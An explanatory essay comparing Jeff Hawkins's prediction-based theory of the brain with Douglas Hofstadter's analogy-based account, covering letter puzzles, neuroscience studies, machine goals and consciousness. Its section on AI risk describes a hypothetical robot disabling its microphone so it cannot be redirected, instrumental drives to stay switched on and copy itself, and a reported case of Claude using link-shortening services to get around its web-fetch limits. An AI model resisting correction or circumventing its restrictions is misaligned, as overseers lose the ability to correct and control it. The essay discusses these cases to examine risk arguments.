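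In a July 2023 essay in The Atlantic, Hofstadter complained that a text GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him, and he objected to people letting such systems write for them.

Hofstadter has changed his view of what machines can do, but he could still keep his claim about analogy. If thinking is analogy-making, a machine that thinks must make analogies, and the experiments on abstract relations suggest that language models have some of the means to do so. There is less support for his method. He expected progress to come from microworld programs like Copycat, but language models acquired a huge range of concepts without anything their designers would recognise as a Slipnet or a temperature. Engineers also succeeded without the mechanism Hawkins thought they needed, so his programme faces the same difficulty.

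Mitchell remains more doubtful about AI systems. In March 2026 she told Riley that a system needs something like models of the world to deal with novelty, and that analogy is very much part of this. She didn't think large language models had that capacity yet. By July, after the unit-distance result, she was willing to call a model's work creative, but she still described AI as an alien kind of intelligence that learns and reasons very differently from people.

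She accepts that reasoning models work, and her doubts are now mostly about whether they get the right answer for the right reason. This matters to her because a model that doesn't may fail where nobody can check it. She recommends controlled experiments, new variations on old tests, and more research on what happens inside the networks.

She also told Strogatz that she doesn't know how to talk about transfer, the use of knowledge in a new domain, when a model has trained on everything. A person who explains heat by comparing it to flowing water is plainly using knowledge of one domain in another. A language model was trained on text about heat, water and the comparison between them, so if it gives the same explanation, it might be making the analogy itself or repeating one from that text.

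## Could either account do the other's work?

Language models learn by predicting text and also solve analogy puzzles, so one system can do both. That doesn't settle whether Hawkins's theory can explain analogy, or whether Hofstadter's can explain prediction. Hawkins thought his theory could explain analogy. In his 2004 book, he writes that "all cortical predictions are predictions by analogy", because situations never repeat exactly and the brain has to fit a stored sequence to new details. For example, a diner who wants to wash their hands in an unfamiliar restaurant looks for a door with a sign, probably towards the back, because other restaurants had one there.

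Hofstadter could have used the same example. Both explain recognition as a loose match between the present and something in memory, but they differ over how much work the mind has to do before making the match.

### A vibraphone and an equation

Hawkins once bought a vibraphone and, though he had never played one, immediately played simple melodies on it from piano music. The player strikes two rows of metal bars with mallets, so the movements are quite unlike those for a piano. Hawkins says that his cortex formed an analogy between the bars and the piano keys, and that this wasn't really different from singing a song in a new key. His theory can explain analogies of this kind because a pianist already has a description of the melody that fits both instruments, and the cortex only has to recall it and fill in the new details.

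Hofstadter calls this analogy too, but he is most interested in cases where the thinker has to change a description before it matches anything. In one such case, which Hawkins himself describes, a mathematician rearranges an equation until part of it looks like one she worked on years ago, then tries the old technique. Hawkins calls this last step prediction by analogy. For Hofstadter, much of the analogy-making happened earlier, while she was looking for a form in which the two equations matched, and the memory-prediction framework has no mechanism for that search.

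Hawkins offers practical advice instead, such as rearranging the parts of a problem, drawing a puzzling picture upside down, or doing something else for a while. He had spent years trying to make handheld computers read ordinary handwriting when he thought of the keyboard. Typing is hard and unintuitive, yet millions of people learn it because it works. He therefore designed Graffiti, an alphabet that users had to learn in order to write on the screen. In Hofstadter's terms, a concept had slipped, because the user now had to adapt to the computer.

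### The alphabet as a tune

Hofstadter's xyz puzzle is a good test of the difference between the two accounts. If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to? Nobody seems to have given this puzzle to a model built on Hawkins's theories, so the answers below are inferences from the designs.

Hawkins and Ahmad's sequence memory can learn the alphabet, but it can only predict the next letter. After x, y and z, it would predict a if it had been trained on the alphabet in a repeating loop; otherwise it would predict nothing. It has no way to represent one string changing into another. It also couldn't apply what it learned about abc to ijk, unless someone had given related letters overlapping codes.

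The hierarchy in the 2004 book would do better, because it can store a tune as the steps between notes. The same method works for letters:

| Strings | Steps before the change | Steps after the change |
|---|---|---|
| abc to abd | +1, +1 | +1, +2 |
| ijk to ijl | +1, +1 | +1, +2 |
| xyz, read forwards | +1, +1 | +1, then past the end |
| xyz to wyz, read backwards | −1, −1 | −1, −2 |

On this description, ijk is the tune of abc in another key, so recalling how abc changed to abd gives ijl, the answer most people choose. The same change to xyz would put the last note beyond z. Copycat occasionally answers wyz, which is the tune of abd read from right to left, with every upward step turned into a downward one.

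A sequence memory would store a tune and its upside-down version as two unrelated sequences. When its prediction for xyz failed, the hierarchy would pass the problem upward to look for another stored sequence that fitted, but it has no procedure for turning the sequence it already has upside down.

### The alphabet as an object

A column in the Thousand Brains theory might get further. Suppose it had stored the alphabet as a line, with one letter at each location. The theory allows a column to recognise a rotated object, and rotating a line by a half-turn swaps its ends and reverses every step along it. If the column matched abc to xyz with a half-turn, a would correspond to z, b to y and c to x. The step from c to d would become a step from x to w, which gives wyz.

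A single estimate of orientation would then replace several slippages in Copycat, including "first" to "last" and "successor" to "predecessor". This is an advantage over storing the alphabet only as a sequence. However, the column would have to match a with z because both are at an end, and ignore that they are different letters. If it ignored the letters in every puzzle, nothing would favor ijl over hjk, because ijk contains neither end of the alphabet and fits equally well in both directions.

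Other puzzles need changes that rotation can't produce. The solver has to treat two letters as one unit to turn ijkk into ijll, and apply "successor" to the lengths of groups to turn mrrjjj into mrrjjjj. For the second puzzle, the column would have to switch from its reference frame for the alphabet to one for numbers, and Hawkins's theory doesn't explain what would make it switch. In Copycat, the groups already found in the string can prompt the switch.

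### Copycat and a stream of letters

Copycat does no better at Hawkins's task. It can't learn permanent concepts, so showing it the alphabet a thousand times would teach it nothing. It also receives each puzzle all at once, so it doesn't predict which letter will come next or when, and it has no equivalent of the surprise a person feels when a step is missing.

Hofstadter's Copycat program has something like the feedback in Hawkins's hierarchy, because its active concepts guide what codelets look for next. But when codelets don't find what they are looking for, only the current description changes, whereas Hawkins and Ahmad's network also learns from a failed prediction.

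Seek-Whence, Hofstadter's program for number sequences, came closer to prediction, because finding the pattern behind a sequence also gives the next number. But it depended on concepts that people had built in. To do both jobs, a system would have to learn its concepts from experience and be able to change which ones it applies.

### Maps of birds and vowels

One way to connect the two accounts would be to show that the brain gives concepts reference frames. In 2016 Constantinescu and colleagues tested this with drawings of a bird whose neck and legs could each change in length. The two lengths defined a two-dimensional space in which each point was a different bird. As Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020) describe the task in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, volunteers first learned that certain birds went with certain Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird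 change shape for one second and imagined the change continuing for another four. They then chose the symbol that went with the bird they would have reached.

The researchers looked for signs of grid cells. Neighbouring grid cells have hexagonal grids with the same orientation, so their combined activity should rise and fall every 60 degrees as the direction of movement changes. The scans showed this pattern for directions in the space of birds, in brain regions similar to those active when people navigate real space. The pattern was still there more than a week later.

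This is fairly good evidence that the brain can treat two graded features as a map, although a scan can't identify individual grid cells. The birds were also an unusually tidy concept, and it isn't clear what the two axes would be for one as varied as Hofstadter's "shadow".

Kaya and her co-authors looked for the same six-fold pattern in responses to vowels, which people hear every day. Two frequencies largely determine which vowel a listener hears, so a sound that glides from one vowel to another follows a path across a plane. They played 30 such glides to 22 Italian speakers while recording electrical activity at the scalp, and did not find the pattern. The responses seemed to follow the vowels' phonetic features instead. Scalp recordings pick up deep brain regions poorly, so grid cells could have been active but undetected. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every two-dimensional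 set of concepts has a grid.

Results for other spaces are also mixed. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* describes its evidence of grid-like activity as incomplete. *The neural representation of absolute direction during mental navigation in conceptual spaces* reports a code for the direction between word meanings, but this code differs from the six-fold one. In all these experiments, people moved within one space. Hofstadter's kind of analogy would connect two spaces. A shared code might help only if the brain could work out which parts of the two spaces correspond.

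### The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine

The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine is a computer model that learns a structure by prediction and applies it to new contents. Whittington, Muller and colleagues built it to explain the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex (*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, 2020). The model moves around a network of linked points, each with an arbitrary object such as a banana. At every step it receives the current object and the name of the relation it has just followed, such as "north" or "parent", and learns to predict the next object.

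The model represents its position in the structure separately from the objects it finds there. In simplified form, it updates its position g when it follows a relation r by:

new g = W_r × old g

W_r is a set of learned weights for that relation. The weights must bring the model to the same position by every route that leads to the same place. Following "uncle", for example, has to have the same effect as following "father" and then "brother":

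W_uncle × g = W_brother × W_father × g

A second group of cells binds each position to the object found there. The model learns the weights for relations slowly, through backpropagation over many environments, and reuses those weights in new environments. It stores the links between positions and objects quickly and separately for each environment.

After training on many short rankings, the model could learn a new one, A > B > C > D > E, and correctly answer that B is three places above E. After training on family trees, it learned that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's mother, and inferred that Fran is Bob's niece without having been given that relationship between them.

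The model also developed cells resembling the brain's grid cells and place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. When an animal enters a new enclosure, its place cells seem to start firing in random new locations. If the model is right, these tend to be places where the same grid cells are active as before. Whittington and colleagues checked this in recordings from seven rats and four mice, and found correlations of 0.32 and 0.27, close to the model's 0.31. The correlations are modest but higher than chance would produce.

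This model comes closer to joining the two accounts than the bird experiment does. It learns as Hawkins thinks a brain should, and it carries a system of relations from one set of things to another, as Gentner's theory of analogy requires. But it always receives the names of the relations, and each new environment has the kind of structure it trained on. It therefore never has to choose whether to treat a situation as a ranking or a family, or switch from "successor" to "predecessor" when the first fails. Whittington and his colleagues also say it isn't biophysically realistic.

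Hawkins's former colleague Dileep George later developed a similar idea from sequence memory. In 2021 he and his colleagues described a model that keeps several copies of each observation for different contexts, much as Hawkins and Ahmad's network has two sets of cells for the letter C. The model links the copies into a map by learning to predict what comes next. When it enters another room with the same layout, it can reuse the map and learn only the new observations.

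In 2023 Sivaramakrishnan Swaminathan, George and others extended this approach to language. Their model stores templates with slots, retrieves one that suits the context, and fills the slots with new words. It therefore chooses a structure, which the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine doesn't have to do. But it chooses among templates it has already learned, whereas in Hofstadter's harder puzzles the solver has to change the description itself.

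### Analogy and the frontal cortex

Brain imaging might show whether finding an analogy requires something beyond ordinary recognition. Geake and Hansen (2005) scanned 12 adults as they chose the best of four plausible answers to each of 55 letter puzzles adapted from Copycat. Activity in several frontal areas on both sides of the brain varied with the depth of the analogy. But deeper analogies are probably also harder, and many difficult tasks activate these areas, so the scans don't isolate slippage.

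Studies of brain injury can show which areas a task needs. For *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) recruited 247 patients with damage on one side of the brain. In the analogy test, the patients saw a set of coloured numbers and chose which of two other sets followed the same rule. The rule might be that the numbers steadily get larger, or that one is the odd one out. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

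| Group | Analogy | Matching by appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 79% | 99% |
| Damage towards the back of the brain | 77% | 98% |
| Left frontal damage | 73% | 97% |
| Right frontal damage | 63% | 96% |

Patients with frontal damage found analogies difficult, but could still match sets that looked alike. This is weak evidence against a single mechanism for recognition and analogy, because the matching task was so easy that almost everyone scored near the maximum. Damage to any process that matters more for hard tasks could have produced the same scores.

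In half the analogy questions, the rule moved from one feature to another, such as from colour to size, which resembles a simple slippage. All the groups found these questions harder. Patients with right frontal damage did worse than those with left frontal damage on both kinds of question, so the results don't point to a brain area specialised for moving a rule between features. The same right frontal network also mattered for a standard test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

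Studies also disagree about which side matters more. A smaller study by Urbanski and colleagues (2016) found that damage near the front of the left frontal lobe impaired analogy. Mole and his co-authors object that the study couldn't assess several other frontal areas because too few of its patients had damage there. Either way, knowing which region a task needs doesn't reveal which algorithm the region runs, so Hawkins could say that the frontal cortex applies the common algorithm to more abstract patterns.

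### Different levels or different problems?

Some of this evidence fits the view that the two accounts are compatible because they describe different levels. On this view, Hawkins describes what patches of cortex do, and Hofstadter describes what a whole mind does with them. Goertzel comes close to this view in his 2004 review, which places both men in the same philosophy of mind. He found little wrong with Hawkins's theory of the brain, but thought it left out much of what leads from neurons to thought.

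Goertzel thought Hawkins had left out attractors, which are patterns of activity that tend to keep going once they start, and evolutionary learning, in which patterns compete and the successful ones spread. He also thought Hawkins had neglected the larger effects of strengthening synapses between cells that fire together. He suspected that, across large groups of cells, this could amount to reasoning with probabilities, though he called the idea speculative. He wanted to know, too, how the brain turns a pattern spread over many cells into a single token that a higher region can combine with others.

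These additions might make a cortex behave more like Copycat, where descriptions compete and the stronger ones influence what codelets build next. Goertzel also suggested that a mind might choose among possible predictions by favouring simple patterns, patterns relevant to its goals, or patterns that its genes have prepared it to find. Copycat's conceptual depths are a built-in preference like the last of these, but they come from programmers instead of evolution.

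On the other view, Hawkins and Hofstadter disagree about which part of thinking is hard. Hawkins thinks the hard part is learning a good model of the world. Once a brain has one, he thinks, analogy requires little more, because the mechanism for analogy is "everywhere in the cortex". Hofstadter's group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, says brains' crucial task is to "put their fingers on the essence of the situations facing them".

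The xyz puzzle supports Hofstadter. Most adults know the alphabet perfectly, yet many never think of wyz, so a good model of the letters isn't enough to find it. But the extra ability may not need a separate mechanism. Language models have learned to redescribe some problems without anyone building in a Slipnet, although the models that do this best learned through reinforcement as well as prediction. This makes the two accounts easier to combine than Hawkins's and Hofstadter's methods suggest.

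Prediction can also correct a weakness in Hofstadter's account. Hawkins tells how the astronomer Johannes Kepler explained the spacing of the six known planets by fitting the five regular solids between their orbits. The analogy was beautiful but false. Copycat's temperature measures how well the parts of a description fit together, so Kepler's orderly scheme would probably have scored very well. But the scheme didn't match Tycho Brahe's more precise observations, from which Kepler later worked out that the planets move in ellipses.

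## Goals, selves and consciousness in machines built on each account

Neither prediction nor analogy-making gives a machine goals. Hawkins thinks this is why intelligent machines needn't be dangerous. He makes the argument in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), which has separate chapters on the existential risks of machine intelligence and human intelligence.

### A map with no destination

Hawkins divides the brain into the neocortex and older parts, which supply hunger, fear and other drives. He imagines a conversation in which the older parts report hunger and the neocortex answers that it knows two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them, but the older parts react to "tiger" by releasing chemicals that make the neocortex drop the plan to cross the field. Hawkins compares a model of the world to a map, which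 "has no motivations on its own". A machine with only a copy of the neocortex would therefore know where the tigers were but have no drive to avoid them.

The division simplifies the anatomy, since birds and reptiles have a structure related to the neocortex, and human thought also depends on older parts of the brain such as the thalamus. But the argument requires only that learning and motivation be separable, wherever the boundary lies.

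Hawkins accepts that a useful machine needs goals. Construction robots sent to Mars, for example, would need the goal of building. He expects designers to choose the goals and add safeguards, much as carmakers fit brakes that come on automatically before a collision. A machine could cause a catastrophe by pursuing its goal, he says, only if it accepted a first instruction but ignored later ones, and also controlled so many resources that nobody could stop it. He considers both conditions unlikely.

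The writer Sam Harris (2021) questioned Hawkins about AI risk in a podcast episode, *The Future of Intelligence*. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Harris argued that with such a complex system, there must be countless ways to stumble into grave danger. Hawkins replied that there was a risk, but not an existential one, because machines would have only the part of the brain that people gave them.

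### The robot that fetches coffee

Some AI safety researchers accept most of Hawkins's picture of the brain but reject his conclusion. They point out that some part of a Mars robot has to do the job of the older brain and judge which plans are good. If that part understood the world well, it would need motives of its own, and the designers would face the same problem again. So it has to be a fairly simple program that only approximates what people want. For example, if it rated as good any plan that raised a company's share price, a clever enough machine might break into the stock exchange's computers.

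The judging program also has to approve of steps it has no concept of. For example, a machine that makes oxygen for a Mars colony needs a gear, and the gear needs lubricant. If the program has no concept of lubricant, it has to learn to approve of it because it leads to something already approved. Values learned this way can drift from the original goal. Hawkins himself encourages people to use the neocortex to override the older brain's urges. If a person's neocortex can do that, an artificial one might override the goals its designers gave it.

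The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee to show how a machine could come to ignore later instructions. Suppose the robot wants only to fetch coffee, and it sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. If it hears the new order, it will never fetch the coffee, so switching off its microphone serves its present goal, even though nobody programmed it to disobey. Steve Omohundro pointed out more generally that many different goals lead to the same means, such as staying switched on, keeping the same goal and copying oneself. A designer could choose a better goal, such as fetching coffee unless told otherwise, but nobody knows how to install a complicated goal reliably.

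A milder version of this problem has occurred in a real system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. The company judged that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. The case shows that a trained system can work around a restriction without anyone building in hunger or a fear of death. It doesn't test Hawkins's design, because Claude isn't a copy of the neocortex and learned from human writing, which contains plenty of people getting around rules. It does support Hawkins's point about resources, since Claude came nowhere near being unstoppable.

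### Could a machine think without goals?

Engineers could try to build something closer to Hawkins's map, a machine that answers questions and leaves action to people. It would still need the goals of learning about the world and answering questions. It could stop working on a question after a set time, and ask users for their preferences whenever an answer depended on them.

A hard problem offers far more lines of thought than anyone can follow, so a thinker has to keep choosing which to pursue, and that requires some sense of what is worthwhile. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients whose brain damage had greatly reduced their emotions. They made disastrous decisions, and often couldn't decide at all. Yet their ability to solve problems was largely intact, so these cases are stronger evidence that people need emotion to run their lives than that they need it to think.

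Language models provide more direct evidence. A model trained only to predict text contains a great deal of knowledge and comes fairly close to having no goals. But engineers have already added something like motivation to reasoning models by also training them with reinforcement learning, because it made the models better at solving problems.

### Consciousness and the off switch

According to *A new theory of intelligence*, a review of the 2021 book, Hawkins expects machines with human-level intelligence within two or three decades and thinks they might well be conscious. He explains consciousness in terms of attention and memory. As a person attends to one thing after another, the brain keeps a record that the person can recall.

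Hawkins asks readers to imagine that they washed their car today and that someone then returned every synapse in their brain to the state it was in that morning. They would deny having washed the car. If they saw a video, they would accept that they had done it but insist they couldn't have been conscious at the time. Hawkins concludes that awareness depends on continuously forming memories of one's thoughts and actions. A machine that had a model of the world and formed such memories could therefore be conscious too.

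The example shows that people need memory to know later that they were conscious, but not that they need it to be conscious at the time. Under some sedatives that block lasting memories, a patient may complain of pain during a procedure and remember nothing an hour later. Most people would say the pain was real. Hawkins could reply that the patient still had a memory lasting a few seconds, which is enough for awareness. But the person washing the car had that kind of memory too, so erasing the day's memories in the evening couldn't show that awareness depends on such brief memory.

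Hawkins says he would have "no concerns about unplugging a conscious machine". He points out that people turn off every night when they go to sleep, and that a machine won't care if someone scraps it unless its designers have given it fears and emotions. One reader, in notes on *A Thousand Brains*, adds the moral premise that people have obligations to intelligences with fears and emotions, so unplugging a machine with no built-in fear of death would not be like murder. The reader also asks what would happen if a machine developed emotions by itself.

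Sleep is a poor comparison for scrapping a machine, because sleepers wake up. The point about fear is better, but fear isn't the only thing that makes killing wrong. Someone who didn't fear death and was killed painlessly would still lose everything they had hoped to do. Hawkins's machine would lose nothing only if it had no goals, but a useful machine has goals, and scrapping it would prevent it from achieving them. So his argument also needs the claim that a goal has no moral weight unless the machine feels something about it.

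The neuropsychologist Mark Solms connects consciousness to survival more closely. He argues that consciousness exists to deliver feelings, that feelings measure needs, and that only something with a drive to survive has needs. If he is right, the machine Hawkins describes is impossible, because it would need a drive to survive in order to be conscious, and that drive would probably make it care about being switched off.

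### How a self arises

Hofstadter approaches consciousness through the self. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he argues that a self is a pattern that arises when a system with a rich set of concepts comes to represent itself. He models this on a discovery by the logician Kurt Gödel. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to keep self-reference out of the formal language they designed for mathematics. Gödel found a way to represent the language's statements as numbers, so that some statements about numbers were also about themselves, including one that amounts to "I am not provable."

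In the brain, Hofstadter's lower level is the activity of cells, and the higher level consists of what he calls symbols, patterns of activity that represent categories such as "dog". A symbol has meaning because its activity reliably corresponds to things in the world. One symbol comes to represent the person, and it grows through feedback. When Hofstadter was six, he told his class he could smile just like the film cowboy Hopalong Cassidy, and then did it. A child who does this interprets the others' reaction as admiration or embarrassment and adjusts their idea of who they are. That idea affects what they do next. After years of this, the symbol for "I" is too useful and too well established to give up.

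A video camera pointed at its own screen also forms a loop, which can produce stable swirling shapes. Hofstadter doesn't count this as a strange loop because the camera transmits dots of light without recognising anything. In a brain, raw signals become concepts on the way around the loop, a step he elsewhere calls high-level perception, so his theory of the self depends on his theory of analogy. The theory doesn't require the system to be made of any particular material, and he sees no reason why only carbon chemistry could support an "I".

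Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* says that Hofstadter's arguments for his analogies are sometimes compelling but often missing. His comparison with Gödel leaves a large gap, because Gödel's statement refers to itself but nobody thinks it feels anything. Hofstadter adds perception, memory and a growing set of concepts, which make a brain very different from a formula, but he still has to explain why a system with all of these would have experiences.

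### Souls of different sizes

Hofstadter thinks selves come in degrees, which he calls sizes of soul, using "soul" in a non-religious sense. He jokingly measures them in hunekers, after the critic James Huneker, who wrote that "small-souled men" should not attempt a certain Chopin study. An average adult has about 100 hunekers and a newly fertilised egg has almost none. Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* suggests that Gandhi might have had 200.

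A mosquito has hardly any categories and so hardly any self. A dog has more of both, because it knows which things it can carry around the house without punishment and often notices when its owner is unhappy with it. But its memory of events is rudimentary, and Hofstadter doubts that it can imagine how things might have gone differently.

Hofstadter thinks a being's moral standing broadly depends on the size of its soul. He ate chicken and fish but no mammals for about 20 years, then gave up chicken and fish too while revising his chapter on souls. But he doesn't apply the scale strictly. He thinks a two-year-old has a much smaller soul than a twenty-year-old, yet he would be no more willing to sacrifice the child, partly because the child's soul could grow much larger. He gives less weight to the potential of a five-month fetus, whose life he thinks counts for less than its mother's.

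Newborn babies are a harder case for Hofstadter. *I Am Not a Strange Loop* quotes his remark that a newborn "simply has no 'I'". Most people would think that a newborn's pain matters as much as an adult's. The size of a self may help explain how much a being loses by dying, but it seems a poor measure of how much that being's suffering matters.

The scale also seems to conflict with another of his claims. According to Physics Today's *I Am a Strange Loop*, he thinks human brains, unlike animal brains, are universal, meaning they can simulate any pattern. This seems to set a sharp boundary, since a system either has this ability or lacks it. Hofstadter could answer that universality determines how large a self can become, and that its current size depends on experience.

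### What a machine would need

Hofstadter applied this standard to Stanley, a robot car that drove itself across the Nevada desert in 2005. A research director at Intel, which made Stanley's computer hardware, said that Stanley thinks. Hofstadter compared Stanley to an ant following a scent trail, and he didn't think it would gain a self by turning its camera on its own body. He thought it would also need categories that could keep growing, memories of thousands of its own experiences, and hopes and fears about the future, and would have to think about its near misses and how they might have ended. Metacat's record of its own failures was a small step in this direction, but all its experiences were of letter puzzles.

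Language models have a far larger range of concepts than Stanley had, but it's less clear that they meet the other requirements. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so one conversation doesn't change how it represents itself in the next. An agent that keeps a record of its actions and consults it comes closer to meeting them. If it had built up a self this way, Hofstadter's account would give it some moral standing, and more as that self grew. Erasing the only copy of the record would then matter more than switching the machine off, because a saved pattern could start again. If a two-year-old's potential counts, a half-trained machine's might too. Hawkins would give these machines moral standing only if they had fears or emotions.

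Asking a machine whether it has a self wouldn't settle the question, since a model trained on human writing can use the word "I" fluently with or without one. Researchers would have to look inside it, as they did when they found a model of the board in the Othello network. They could try to find the machine's representation of itself, alter it, and see whether the machine's behaviour changed to match. A matching change would be good evidence that the machine represents itself, but it wouldn't show that the machine was conscious.

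### Self-reference that nobody built in

In September 2026 Aaronson argued that the success of language models had refuted the idea he took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, because nobody had to build self-reference into the networks, the chips or the training. He doesn't count the instructions that tell a model about its role, since it doesn't need them to behave intelligently, or the way a model reads its own output as it writes, which he considers ordinary feedback. In his view, models learned to talk about themselves from the same training that taught them to talk about Pokémon and plate tectonics.

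Aaronson compares this to electronic computers, which can run programs that take their own code as input. Engineers never had to add that ability, because it came with being able to run any program. He thinks the old idea that proved right was that intelligence is about prediction and prediction is about compression. That is closer to Hawkins's view than to Hofstadter's. In a comment on the post, Alexis Hunt objected that self-reference isn't completely absent, because developers use models to supervise the training of other models.

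Aaronson's argument is convincing against anyone who thought engineers would have to design a strange loop before a machine could hold an intelligent conversation. It weakens Hofstadter's theory much less. In 2007 Hofstadter wrote that symbols had arisen in brains as an "unplanned by-product" of the way bigger brains helped animals to survive. Gödel's self-referring statements also appeared in a system whose designers had tried to exclude them. If a strange loop arose in a language model as a by-product of training, this would fit the theory well. Aaronson accepts that a loop might emerge, and that Hofstadter never said in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that anyone would have to engineer one. But he doubts that people who hadn't grown up with the book would find strange loops a useful way to think about language models.

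His doubt is reasonable, because the ability to talk about oneself isn't necessarily a strange loop, and even a real loop might contribute nothing to intelligence. Researchers could test the second possibility by suppressing a model's representation of itself and giving the model problems about other things. If it did just as well, intelligence could produce self-reference but wouldn't need it.

Aaronson still finds consciousness extremely mysterious and leaves open whether self-reference has something to do with it. His position allows for a machine that is highly intelligent but not conscious. Hofstadter, who titled one of his chapters "Consciousness = Thinking", can't easily accept that possibility. Since he now takes the abilities of language models seriously, he would have to conclude either that they are conscious to some degree or that what they do still isn't thinking.
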